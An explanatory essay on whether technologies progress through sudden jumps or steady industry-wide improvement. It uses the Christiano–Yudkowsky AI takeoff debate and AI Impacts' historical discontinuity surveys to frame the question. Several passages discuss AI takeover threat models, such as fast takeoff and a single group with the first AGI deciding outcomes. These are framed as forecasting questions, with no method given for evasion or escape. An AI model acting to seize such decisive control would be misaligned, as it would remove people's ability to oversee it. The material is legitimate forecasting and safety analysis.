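# Innovation-style and industry-style technological progress: are sudden jumps typical of important technologies?

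## What is the difference between innovation-style and industry-style progress?

Technologies tend to improve in one of two ways. Sometimes a few people in a workshop get a new device to work, and it does something that earlier devices did badly or not at all. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 is the usual example. In other cases, thousands of engineers at competing firms each make a product slightly better or cheaper, and the product improves at a fairly steady rate, as computer chips have done for decades.

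Innovation-style progress happens when one new idea or device, often from a small group, carries a capability far past its earlier level. Industry-style progress consists of many improvements by many well-funded actors, and the total grows fairly predictably with the money and labour that go in. The labels come from a 2021 conversation in which the researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to work out why they expected such different things from artificial intelligence. The distinction also applies to other technologies, such as ships, bombs and solar panels, and much of their argument was about how such technologies have developed.

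A metric is the quantity that people use to track a technology, such as the top speed of aircraft, the cost of a solar panel or the error rate of an image-recognition program. The trend is the path the metric has followed so far, which a forecaster can extend into the future. The frontier is the best value that any product or system has reached. In industry-style progress, the frontier stays close to the trend, while in innovation-style progress a single advance can cause a jump, moving the frontier far beyond what people would have expected from the trend.

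### The exchange of September 2021

Christiano is an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned for many years that advanced AI could kill everyone. In September 2021 they discussed how the arrival of AGI would go on a Discord server, where several colleagues watched and joined in. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do, though definitions vary.

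On 21 September, Yudkowsky and Christiano were arguing about the board game Go. A program from the AI company DeepMind had beaten one of the world's best players in 2016, earlier than past progress in computer Go suggested, and they could not agree on how much earlier or what units to measure it in. Yudkowsky then suggested that they disagreed about something more basic, and asked whether AGI would resemble a single innovation or behave more like "a performance metric over an entire large industry". Later that day, Christiano agreed that this was the difference in their views.

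Christiano and Yudkowsky each thought they were describing how technology normally develops. Christiano expected AI to develop like early computers, semiconductors, cars, trains, solar panels or genome sequencing, and he understood Yudkowsky to expect something more like nuclear weapons. He guessed that Yudkowsky, in turn, thought the forecast of smooth progress was the one that relied on an unusual precedent.

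### What Christiano claimed

Christiano's position contains three claims, and a reader could accept some of them without the others.

Christiano argued that innovations usually start with small effects, and he applied this to the Wright Flyer. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who took part in the discussion, summarised his view as saying that things do happen for the first time, but in bad prototypes at small scale, and that the large effects come after a lot of further investment. The claim is about effects on the world, so it allows for a sudden jump in what a device can do, provided the device is not yet good enough for the jump to matter much.

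He also claimed that innovations become more like industries as they scale up. Once a device is good enough to be worth money, it attracts investment and workers, and its progress then comes from their combined work. Christiano thought it was no coincidence that so few people were working on flight when the first aeroplanes were of so little use. He believed that deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, had already made this transition. It had produced startling prototypes early on, and by 2021 it was attracting large investments and, in his view, yielding fewer surprises each year.

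Christiano's boldest claim is that big jumps, already rare, become much rarer as a technology grows in importance. He argued that making something valuable generally takes a lot of work, which he considered a strong fact about technology, and that larger rewards lead more people to do the work, which he considered a somewhat weaker fact about society. Together these imply that an important field will usually be crowded, with many capable and well-funded people already pursuing the same goal. A newcomer is unlikely to find an idea that takes little work and brings a huge benefit, because others have been looking for it. The step from "important" to "crowded" is the weak point, since a field can matter enormously and still be nearly empty if hardly anyone can see that it will matter. Still, of the three claims, this is the one that history could most clearly contradict, because we can check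 whether well-funded fields have jumped less than neglected ones.

Christiano counts an idea as an innovation if the work of finding it is small relative to the work that had already gone into the problem. Yudkowsky asked him about a hypothetical case in which a hundred startups with $10 billion between them are all searching for better AI methods, and one startup with $100 million finds an idea that makes computing power ten times as effective. He wanted to know whether this was a small amount of work or a reasonable return on the whole $10 billion. Christiano called it an innovation. By his definition, large industries can produce innovation-style jumps, but he claims they seldom do.

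### What Yudkowsky replied

Yudkowsky suspected that the smoothness was partly a product of selection, since people who like smooth graphs can always find some industry with a smooth graph for some metric. His immediate complaint was that Christiano had measured progress in Go in "stones", the handicap that a weaker player receives. Yudkowsky thought the obvious metric was Elo, a rating computed from wins and losses, and he worried that somebody had tried different units in hindsight until the jump disappeared. Christiano had a decent answer to this complaint. He was using "stone" as a name for a fixed difference in Elo, and his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before the famous match. He added that the examples of continuous change were not handpicked, since people had looked at all the cases they could find, and he asked for any example other than nuclear weapons of a technology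 with the kind of sudden impact Yudkowsky had in mind.

That answer does not resolve the general worry, which is that someone with enough freedom to choose the metric after the event can make almost any history look gradual or abrupt. A survey of past technologies is therefore useful only if the people who run it choose their metrics for reasons other than the shape of the resulting curve.

Yudkowsky did accept one smooth graph as a fair example, that of world output, the total value of everything the world produces. He thought it was smooth for mundane reasons. World output adds up more small things than almost any other number, and most products pass through many stages, any of which can hold up the rest. If one stage of building a house becomes ten times faster, the house still takes nearly as long, because the other stages are unchanged. So total output can grow steadily even when some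 of its parts make large, sudden jumps. Yudkowsky also concluded that AI would not affect world output all that much until it was capable enough to bypass the existing economy altogether. As he put it, having 95% of the technology needed to invent a self-replicating organism does not bring even 10% of the impact.

The point about totals seems right, so world output is poor evidence about single technologies. This weakens Christiano's argument less than it might seem, because he also relied on individual technologies such as cars and semiconductors, where there is much less averaging.

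Yudkowsky's remaining reply was that AGI need not behave like an industry. He said he expected it to be different from coal, nuclear weapons and viral biology, and that this was a large part of why he expected a disaster. In his view, whether there is an undiscovered, compact method of general reasoning is a fact about the physical world, and the history of bridge lengths and ship sizes has no bearing on it.

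These replies imply different things about how common jumps are. If smooth graphs are mostly a result of selection, then jumps are common and a jump in AGI would be normal. If AGI is an exception, Yudkowsky may be right about it even if jumps are as rare as Christiano believes. Christiano said he could not tell which of the two Yudkowsky meant, but the conversation moved on without a clear answer. The distinction matters because the historical record can show whether jumps are common, but much less about whether a technology that does not yet exist will be an exception.

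### Two ends of a range

Few technologies sit at either extreme. Christiano placed the atomic bomb further towards the innovation end than almost anything else, but a huge and expensive state programme built it. A technology's position also changes over time. Flight began with two bicycle makers and grew into one of the world's large manufacturing industries, so its history includes both an early leap and decades of steady improvement.

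Whether progress looks sudden also depends on the metric. Cotra pointed out that Christiano's view predicts smooth progress for quantities that many people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, but not for quantities that hardly anyone is working on, such as the height a machine could fly before the first flight. The first flight was a leap in height flown but made no difference to the cost of travel. Two people may therefore agree on all the facts even if one describes it as a jump and the other as a minor event.

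Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far along AI had come. In Cotra's summary of their analogies, Christiano thought AI's equivalent of the first flight had already happened, with systems such as AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, and that everything since then corresponded to the later growth of aviation. Yudkowsky thought the equivalent would be AGI itself, and that all the AI built so far corresponded to the history of travel before aeroplanes. Most of their other differences follow from this one. Current trends are trends in the technology that will eventually matter if Christiano's analogy is right, but they may not be if Yudkowsky's is.

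### Where the argument came from

The dispute dates to 2008, when thousands of blog readers followed a debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Hanson expected an AI revolution to resemble the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, in which many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries. Each invention makes others possible, as gears lead to steam engines and steam engines to railways, and industrialisation does not occur on any particular day. Yudkowsky expected the decisive part to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Hanson also thought that the first human-level AIs would be copies of human brains running on computers. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain copying, which has made his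 version of the gradual story less relevant.

Christiano (2018) took over the gradualist side in *Takeoff speeds*, contrasting a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread across the wider economy or a large firm. These terms are already very close to the later ones of innovation and industry. He argued that the acceleration was more likely because a slightly worse version of something is easier to figure out how to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still transform the world. He also put the idea as a testable prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

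World output currently doubles about every 25 years, so what Christiano called "slow takeoff" would still be very fast by ordinary standards. The label causes a good deal of confusion because speed and smoothness are separate, and growth can be very steep without any sudden jumps. Christiano also did not rule out a fast takeoff, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts his probability of one at about one in three.

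### What is at stake for forecasters

Under the industry picture, forecasters can extend the trend and expect to be roughly right, and other people can see what is coming. For AI, this would give people time to test systems somewhat weaker than the dangerous ones and to win governments' support. Many competing firms and states would shape the result, so there would be plenty of chances to influence events but no single point from which to control them. Under the innovation picture, a new method may have little in common with the old one, so the old method's trend may be a poor guide to what comes next. Respected experts might still expect transformative AI to be thirty years away when it arrived. Researchers would have to finish their safety work in advance, without trial and error, and whichever group had the first system would largely decide what happened next. A more gradual path therefore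 strengthens the case for working now on the capacity to steer governments and companies, and weakens the case for trying to settle every technical detail beforehand.

But a smooth trend does not guarantee a warning. The same essay gives the example of an AI whose intelligence, on a scale like IQ, triples every year, at a time when people can measure it only vaguely. Its rise from 5 to 15 in one year leads to a paper in a minor journal, and its rise from 66 to 200 in a later year changes everything in society. Progress is equally fast in both years, and a historian with the right metric would later draw a regular curve. Yudkowsky allowed that forecasters sometimes do well with trends, but only when the graph is steady, they know what a given level on it means in practice, and that level is not far off compared with the length of the record. These conditions are demanding, and knowing what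 a given level means in practice is probably the hardest to meet for AI.

Where no such graph exists, forecasters often start instead from a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in a comparison group. But someone has to choose the group. Yudkowsky's preferred examples included nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers, Bitcoin and the evolution of humans from apes. Christiano's included chess programs, ships, computers and the Industrial Revolution. Rationalist bloggers call this kind of dispute "reference class tennis", because each side can always respond with another analogy.

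The obvious way to find out how common sudden jumps are is to count them systematically, which requires a rule about what to count. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts, a project that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, excluded cases where a metric leaves zero for the first time, because every metric that starts at zero and later rises must do this once. It judged the base rate of large jumps in trends already under way to be low.

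## How do you measure a sudden jump?

To compare jumps across technologies as different as telegraphs and ships, AI Impacts measures the size of each jump in years. It estimates how long the old trend would have taken to reach the new level, then subtracts the time that actually passed. An advance that arrives a century ahead of the trend is a jump of 100 years, whether the metric is in tons, knots or degrees.

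### From a trend to a number of years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure as it stood in December 2019. The researchers start with a development that somebody suspects was abrupt, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, a machine that pulls seeds out of cotton. They then look for metrics it should have affected. For the gin, these include the amount of cotton one worker can clean in a day, the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth of cotton, and the number of injuries to workers. The choice of metrics depends a good deal on what data they can find.

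The next step is to work out how fast the metric had been improving before each new data point. The researchers judge by eye whether the earlier points look more like a straight line or an exponential curve, and where the current trend began. If a metric was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then climbed steeply, they may start the trend in 1967. They take the average rate between the first and last points of that stretch and extend it forward. For a straight-line trend, the size of the jump is

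jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed

In AI Impacts' example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development has now taken it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and it took five years, so this is a 95-year jump.

Subtracting the elapsed years keeps progress that only makes up for a long pause from counting as a jump. If a metric stays flat for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once, its jump is zero. That seems right if the question is whether someone extending the earlier trend would have been far off, although people who lived through the change might well call it sudden.

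On an exponential trend the metric grows by a constant percentage, so the calculation uses ratios instead of differences. If the metric grows by a fraction g each year, then

jump in years = ln(new value ÷ last value) ÷ ln(1 + g) − years elapsed

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the metric in the example had been growing by a third of one per cent a year, which also comes to 2 units a year at a level of 600. The rise to 800 is then worth about 86 years of growth, and the jump shrinks from 95 years to 81. The two formulas nearly agree here because the increase is small. Had the metric risen sixfold, the straight line would give a jump of 1,495 years and the exponential one of 533.

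### Thresholds and robust jumps

AI Impacts ignores jumps of less than 10 years. It calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate, and one of 100 years or more large.

Measuring jumps in years of progress makes very different technologies comparable, but the size of a jump then depends on how slowly the field was moving before. A tenfold leap is worth only 3.3 years if the metric had been doubling every year, well short of the lowest threshold, but more than 330 years if it had been doubling once a century. Slow technologies therefore reach the thresholds more easily, while a fast-moving field can change a great deal overnight without registering a jump.

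Many jumps found with the formula are not very interesting, because the earlier trend was too short or too noisy to extend with confidence. So a researcher also judged whether each new point was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Most of the jumps failed this test, and AI Impacts calls the ones that passed "robust."

Egypt's pyramids show how the judgement works. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the record for the tallest structure took about seven thousand years to rise from 5 to 13 metres, and then the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres. Grace counted this jump as robust. The next record, the pyramid at Meidum, was also a large jump by the formula, but she did not count it as robust because the trend after Djoser was unclear. This test is subjective, but a subjective test seems hard to avoid, because the formula always returns a number,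 however poor the data.

### Which curve?

The SS Great Eastern, an iron steamship designed by the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel and launched in 1858, was about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat. Working out how many years early it came requires a trend for the size of the world's largest ships. AI Impacts had no such series, so its *Historic trends in ship size* used the Royal Navy's biggest warships instead. They are a reasonable substitute because the size record for all ships cannot have been climbing much faster than the record for warships. The overall record can never be lower than the warship record, and it was only slightly higher three years before the Great Eastern, when the RMS Persia was the largest ship in the world.

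If warship size was growing exponentially, the Great Eastern was 416 years ahead in tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, and 407 years ahead in displacement, the ship's weight. But the warship data fit a hyperbola rather well, a curve that rises to infinity at a definite date. One divided by the cube of the tonnage falls in nearly a straight line over two centuries. On the hyperbolic trend, the Great Eastern was only 11 years ahead in tonnage and 13 in displacement.

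The 11-year figure is weak evidence that the jump was small. The line reaches zero in about 1869, so the hyperbola implied ships of unlimited size by then. A ship launched in 1858 could therefore be at most 11 years ahead of the curve, however large it was. This maximum shrinks as the launch date approaches 1869, so even a huge jump just before then would measure as close to zero years.

On many measures, shipbuilders took about forty years to build a ship larger than the Great Eastern, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was nearly on schedule. It seems fair to call it a large jump, but even assuming exponential growth, the figure of 400 years depends heavily on the trend's starting date. That figure corresponds to average growth of roughly 0.4% a year. Between the Hibernia of 1804 and the Duke of Wellington of 1852, the Navy's record tonnage grew at about 0.8% a year, and a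 trend starting in 1804 would put the Great Eastern a little over 200 years ahead.

The number of jumps in land speed records also depends on how the past trend is drawn. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) finds no jump of more than 10 years if one straight line is fitted to the whole history, but four such jumps, of 12 to 25 years, if the history is split into several straight lines.

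### Which metric?

Nuño Sempere investigated the Great Eastern independently and used its length instead of its tonnage. The ship was 211 metres long, not quite twice as long as its predecessors, and in *Discontinuous Progress* he put it about 40 years ahead. Part of the gap between 40 and 400 years is probably due to his not using AI Impacts' procedure. His figure is close to the 41 years that passed before anyone built a longer ship, and the time rivals take to catch up can be quite different from the time the old trend would have needed to reach that length.

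The first transatlantic telegraph cable is a clearer case, because a single source gives both the size of the jump and the reason to doubt its importance. Until 1858, every message between Europe and North America went by ship, and the fastest ships took more than a week. The cable failed after about six weeks, but while it worked, it carried messages across in hours. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts the jump at 2,085 years, one of the largest in the project.

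That figure is for a message of 140 characters, a length the researchers say they chose somewhat arbitrarily. Grace notes that the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, or about six words an hour. At that speed a message of 1,400 words would take more than nine days, and above roughly that length, sending a letter by ship was faster. So the cable was two thousand years ahead of its time for a short note but no advance for a long report.

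Both descriptions are correct. News of a war or a change in the price of cotton fits in a few words, so sending short messages quickly was probably very valuable. But the total amount of information crossing the ocean changed very little in 1858. Nuclear weapons raise the same difficulty, because they were a huge advance in explosive power per unit of weight but not clearly in explosive power per dollar.

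The metric also counts only messages sent across the Atlantic. Chains of semaphore towers, and later the telegraph, already carried messages over land, but neither could cross an ocean. A metric for message speed anywhere would have included both. AI Impacts expected the narrower metric to make a jump more likely, because it leaves out technologies that might have made progress more gradual.

### A step up and a steeper slope

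The formula is meant to detect a jump in level, in which a metric rises once and may then keep growing at its old pace. A technology can also change the pace itself, which may have larger effects. Johannes Gutenberg's printing press, developed around 1439, is a good example. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* uses estimates by the historians Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden of Western Europe's book output, which doubled about every 104 years before printing and about every 43 years afterwards.

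This difference would hardly be visible in the first year. Over a century, output roughly doubles at the old rate and grows fivefold at the new one. Over two centuries, it grows about fourfold at the old rate and twenty-fivefold at the new one. A single doubling of output in 1450, followed by a return to the old rate, would count as a 104-year jump under the formula, but by 1650 it would have mattered much less than the change in growth rate.

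The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because Buringh and van Zanden had to apply many corrections to the manuscript figures. Universities, monasteries and towns also explain much of the variation in output before printing, so the new slope may reflect the growth of a commercial book market as much as the printing press.

A change in the rate of progress can also look like a jump. Suppose progress on a straight-line trend becomes k times as fast, and the next measurement comes t years later. By then the metric has made k × t years' worth of progress at the old rate, so the formula gives a jump of (k − 1) × t years, even though the metric never rose suddenly. If progress becomes ten times as fast and the next measurement comes after five years, the formula gives a 45-year jump. The same arithmetic holds for exponential growth. If the doubling time fell from 104 years to 43 and the metric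 were measured once a century, that change alone would produce a "jump" of about 140 years.

AI Impacts partly addresses this by keeping the old trend after one surprising advance and accepting that a faster trend has begun only after two in a row. This is sensible, since a single point cannot establish a new rate, but it means that the first two points on a faster trend can both count as jumps.

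Grace saw a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds up, a jump is a sign that more fast progress is coming. Some of the association may come from the method, because a steeper slope and sparse data are enough to create an apparent jump. The method probably doesn't explain all of it, since the biggest jumps are far too large to have arisen this way.

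A metric that has doubled every month for years is progressing fast, but it shows neither a jump nor a change of slope. How soon something will happen is also a separate question, since a steady trend may cross an important threshold next year and a real jump may be a century away.

### Gaps in the data

Book production also shows that jumps are hard to identify when measurements are far apart. Each data point covers the output of the previous hundred years, and before 1500 there is only one per century. The formula gives jumps of 161 years for 900 and 134 for 1200, long before Gutenberg, as well as a jump of 180 years for 1500 that looks like the effect of printing. With points this far apart, a century of slightly higher output than expected is enough to cross the threshold for a large jump. AI Impacts accepts that such figures mean little. The same data could also hide a real jump, because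 if output had tripled in a single year in the 1450s, the total for the century would not show that the increase was sudden.

Hyunseok Park and Christopher Magee take this point much further in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016). Scholars of innovation had reported dramatic leaps in price or performance in industries such as cement, glass, airlines and microcomputers. Park and Magee reply that nobody had shown a statistically reliable jump in performance, and that we should expect apparent leaps in any quickly improving field if many data points are missing. They looked instead for breakthroughs in the patterns of citation between patents.

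They are right to be suspicious of a steep curve with few points on it, but their claim looks too strong as a general rule. The Persia was the largest ship in the world in 1855, so any series of unrecorded larger ships that bridged the gap to the Great Eastern must have appeared within the next three years, and AI Impacts knows of none. Good data just before the suspected jump matters most, and AI Impacts' researchers concentrated their searches there.

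### Totals and records

Combining technologies into one metric can smooth the curve or add a sharp bend, depending on the method. A total tends to hide a leap in one of its parts, as Yudkowsky said of world output. A record tracks only the best performer at each moment. Suppose rockets climb a little higher every year, while another device holds the altitude record but improves more slowly. When rockets overtake it, the record curve bends sharply upwards, even though neither technology has improved unusually fast.

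Grace intuitively expects narrow metrics to jump more, so that the top speed of Volkswagens rises less smoothly than the top speed of all cars. She is not sure this is true, partly because of the rocket case. A forecaster who also plots rockets separately can foresee that jump some time ahead, but would miss it by following only the overall record.

### Choosing the metric afterwards

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Yudkowsky's worry that progress may look gradual only in hindsight, once you know what to put on the graph. The ship data illustrate this. The Navy's record tonnage shows eleven jumps of more than 10 years when measured against the usual trends and none when measured against the hyperbola, but a shipowner in 1850 probably would not have thought to plot the inverse cube of tonnage to predict future ships.

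Hindsight also lets people create a jump by choosing a metric that shows one. AI Impacts gives the joke example of average weekly seltzer deliveries from a particular shop to one researcher's street, around the time her household discovered that the shop was the cheapest. The project excluded metrics like this. It also assumed that trends were linear or exponential unless the data very clearly showed otherwise, and generally didn't search for a better fit, which leaves much less room to hide a jump by choosing a curve afterwards. But it picked cases partly because someone already suspected a jump, so any remaining bias probably makes jumps look more common than they are.

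The remedy is to choose the metric before knowing the result. A forecaster would write down the quantity, the source of the data, how often to measure it, and the rule for extending the trend. Historians cannot do this for 1858, but they can prefer metrics that people were already following for their own reasons. Shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, a title for the fastest liner across the Atlantic, for decades before an aeroplane made the crossing, so historians did not invent crossing speed as a metric to make aeroplanes look sudden.

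This deals with cherry-picking, but perhaps the harder part of the objection is that people at the time may not know which quantity will matter. A forecaster in 1850 who committed to tracking the speed of the fastest mail ship could have kept an accurate graph for the next twenty years without the telegraph ever appearing on it.

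## How often have technologies made sudden jumps?

Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 trends from 21 areas of technology, ranging from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct. Just over half of the trends (20) had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 (32%) had at least one robust jump of a century or more. Grace's post announcing the results gives the number of trends as both 37 and 38, but the discrepancy makes no real difference.

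### The AI Impacts count

The researchers counted 88 jumps of ten years or more. Of these, 39 were large, 20 were robust, and 14 were both. One event can cause jumps in several trends, so the 88 jumps came from only 63 events, and the 14 large robust ones came from just ten:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, around 2650 BC
- the Great Eastern, 1858
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866
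- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919
- the George Washington Bridge in New York, 1931
- the first nuclear weapons, 1945
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957
- a ceramic superconductor with the formula YBa2Cu3O7, 1987

The pyramid counts three times because the project kept three overlapping records of the tallest structure. The Great Eastern counts twice, for tonnage and displacement, and the flight counts twice, for carrying passengers and for carrying bombs.

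The average trend had about one large robust jump per thousand years, and only 1.4% of new data points were jumps of this kind. But each one is so big that they made up 14% of a trend's total progress on average. So the chance that a trend will have such a jump next year is about one in a thousand, but Grace puts the chance that a given level of performance will arrive in one at around 14%. This is an average over very unequal cases, since two thirds of the trends had no large robust jump, and in the others such jumps supplied 38% of the progress.

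Eighteen trends had no jump of even ten years. One was the bandwidth-distance product, which multiplies the amount of information a medium can carry by the distance it can carry it. It rose without a jump from 1840 to 2015, from the early telegraph to optical fibre. Total bandwidth across the Atlantic also grew without jumps between 1956 and 2018, although the cables changed from copper to fibre. Particle accelerators had no jumps on any of the three measures that AI Impacts tried. The two artificial intelligence trends, in chess and image recognition, had none either.

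A famous invention can matter a great deal without causing a jump in the obvious metric, and penicillin is perhaps the most surprising example. American deaths from syphilis show no jump between 1916 and 2015, and they fell fastest slightly before penicillin could plausibly have been in wide use. An earlier drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", already worked. Grace found little sign that penicillin was much more effective than this drug for patients who took it, but it was far less unpleasant to take, so more people probably got treated.

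### Why the true rate is probably lower

AI Impacts started with developments that someone already suspected were abrupt, including some suggested in response to a bounty. Its researchers therefore describe their figures as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump.

Some features of the survey push the count down, so it is hard to say how loose the bound is. The researchers often had data for only part of a trend's history and may have missed jumps at other times. For seven trends, the data were so poor that they could do little more than check whether one particular development might have been a jump, and they counted no jumps in any of the seven. Without these seven, the share of trends with a large robust jump rises from 32% to about 39%.

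Grace also came to think that jumps were more common than she had believed. She had expected to find few because many famous candidates turned out not to be jumps, but the project later found a good number in places where nobody was particularly looking for them. The selection of cases may therefore have inflated the figures less than one would expect. AI Impacts' *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* (2020) lists around fifty candidates that the project never fully investigated. One is the Haber process for making ammonia, on which the researchers withdrew an earlier verdict because of a complication in the data.

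The data are worst for the distant past. In the data, Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin is a jump of 10 to 25 years, but two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 are jumps of more than a thousand years each. The researchers suspect that they don't know about the machines in between. Long periods with little data also distort the yearly rates. Averaging the rates of the individual trends gives 0.1% a year for large robust jumps, but pooling the years of all the trends gives only about 0.02%, because a few trends span thousands of years with hardly any data points.

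Much of this also depends on judgement, particularly about which jumps are robust. Grace would not be surprised if more work changed one or two of the ten events, but she would be surprised if it added or removed more than three. That confidence seems fair for jumps this large, because an error of a few decades would make no difference. The total of 88 deserves much less weight, since most of those jumps were not robust.

 

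### Which kinds of metric jumped

AI Impacts sorted its metrics in two ways. The first has four categories. Technical metrics measure basic physical quantities, such as the energy of a particle beam, and product metrics measure things people use, such as ships. Industry metrics cover a whole industry, such as all the books printed in a century, and societal metrics cover society at large, such as deaths from a disease. The second has three categories. Features, such as the size of a ship, are desirable but not the main point of the work. Measures of performance, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day, come close to its purpose, and measures of value also take account of cost.

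| Kind of metric | Trends | Jumps of 10+ years | Trends with a jump | Large jumps | Trends with a large jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 73 | 13 | 32 | 11 |
| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All other kinds | 8 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Product features averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, against 0.7 for everything else. This comparison is weakened by overlap among the 16 product trends. Four of them measure the height of structures in slightly different ways and two measure the size of warships, and these six account for at least half of the 73 jumps. The gap also narrows if we count only whether a trend ever jumped. Product trends had around four times as many jumps per trend as technical ones, but were less than twice as likely to have any.

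The survey provides no good evidence that whole industries make sudden jumps, and little evidence that they don't, because its figures for industry and societal metrics are too small to support a conclusion. Both kinds of metric fall under "all other kinds" in the table, where all five jumps come from a single trend. That trend appears to be book production, which has sparse data and no robust jumps.

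The difference between features and performance fits Cotra's point that progress should be smoothest in the quantities people are trying hardest to improve. None of the six product-performance trends had a large jump. But six is a small sample. Two of the trends had ten-year jumps, and two more would have doubled the share to two thirds. There were only three measures of value. None of them jumped, but poor data would have made a jump hard to see. Selection could also affect these comparisons, since outsiders may be better at spotting a sudden leap in the height of a tower than in the speed of light through a gas.

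### A less selective sample

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem. For *A prior for technological discontinuities*, he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. The list's editors were probably not thinking about jumps when they wrote it. He read about each technology, mostly in its Wikipedia article, and judged whether its history contained a jump. He decided that 19 had one, 13 might have, and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the jumps "big", which is 24% of the sample.

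Sempere guessed that about a third of his 12 big jumps would count as large and robust under AI Impacts' procedure. That would be four technologies out of 50, which he rounded up to about 10%. A commenter from the AI Impacts project checked this guess against the project's own findings. The project had investigated eight of the same technologies, including seven where Sempere saw a plausible big jump, and had found a large robust jump in three of those seven. Applying that ratio to all 12 gives about five out of 50, again roughly 10%, although seven cases are too few to be conclusive.

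The two surveys also count different things as jumps. Sempere included radar because its total progress during the Second World War was so fast, even though it came through several successive versions. AI Impacts might have recorded the same history as a change in the rate of progress. He also suspected that his interest in jumps led him to see too many of them. But he could include technologies that nobody had measured well, and he thought AI Impacts' test for robustness excluded real jumps along with doubtful ones. His main example was the fall in book prices after printing arrived.

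His yearly rates depend heavily on the starting date. Counting from the first mention of each technology, the average wait for a big jump was 1,055 years, or about 0.1% a year. That count includes the very long time when people were thinking about flight but could not build an engine. When he left out printing and counted from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later, the average wait fell to 88 years, or roughly 1% a year. Both figures cover only technologies that eventually jumped, so the chance for a technology picked at random is lower.

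One in ten is probably a better starting estimate than one in three for the share of technologies that make a large, clear jump, because Sempere's sample was not chosen for its jumps. The estimate still depends on one person's quick reading of 50 histories.

### Small steps and long trends

Researchers in marketing and engineering have studied this question with different methods and reached conclusions that appear to contradict each other. Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis found in 2005 that 14 technologies had followed step-like paths. Christopher Magee and his co-workers have found steady exponential improvement in almost every case they have studied.

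Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, followed up the earlier work by studying 25 technologies from six markets, including lighting, computer memory and car batteries. They recorded the best product on sale each year, judged by the quality that mattered most to customers, and counted any improvement as a step. By this definition nearly every technology moves in steps, because the best product changes only when someone launches a better one.

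Their model of steps and waits predicted the last five years of data better than the smooth curves they tried, but this is weaker evidence for sudden progress than it sounds. In the versions that used only past performance, the median error was 0.20 for the step model, 0.24 for a forecast of no improvement, and 0.45 for an exponential curve. Many of the technologies typically went three to five years between steps, so a forecast of no improvement often does well over a five-year test.

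The typical steps were also modest. By the model's estimates, magnetic storage improved by about 42% every 15 months, and incandescent bulbs by about 12% every 20 years. A step of the usual size after the usual wait matches the long-run trend, so AI Impacts' formula would give a jump of zero in both cases. Even if magnetic storage had improved almost threefold after the usual wait, it would have been only two and a half years ahead of its trend. If bulbs had improved by 39% after the usual wait, they would have been about 39 years ahead. The same progress can therefore look like a staircase on a graph covering ten years and a smooth curve on one covering fifty.

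Sood and colleagues also found that as more technologies competed in a market, steps became smaller and the waits between them longer. This gives some support to Christiano's claim about crowded fields, but they counted rival technologies and had no data on research spending.

The evidence for smooth trends comes from longer records. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, examined 28 technological domains and found that an exponential curve fitted performance over time well in every one. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) describe such trends as random walks around an exponential, a result they credit to J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond. In such a random walk, each year brings an average gain plus a random surprise, and the next year starts from the resulting level. Making ten years of average progress in a single year would require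 a surprise about ten times the average gain. How often that happens depends on how common very large surprises are, and a good overall fit is weak evidence of that.

Fit is usually measured by r², the share of the variation in the data that the fitted line accounts for, and Magee and colleagues treated values above 0.7 as good. Suppose a technology doubles in performance every five years for fifty years, except for one leap at the midpoint equal to a century of progress at that rate. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of performance would still have an r² of about 0.84. Magee and colleagues also applied other statistical checks, but a close fit mainly shows that improvement continued over a long period, and it does not rule out a jump along the way. So when Park and Magee claim that nobody had shown a reliable jump, they are reporting a lack of evidence for jumps, which is weaker than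 evidence that there were none.

According to Singh and colleagues, reliable measurements exist for just over 30 domains, which account for less than 15% of American patents. Hardly anyone has made such measurements for large fields such as software and clinical medicine.

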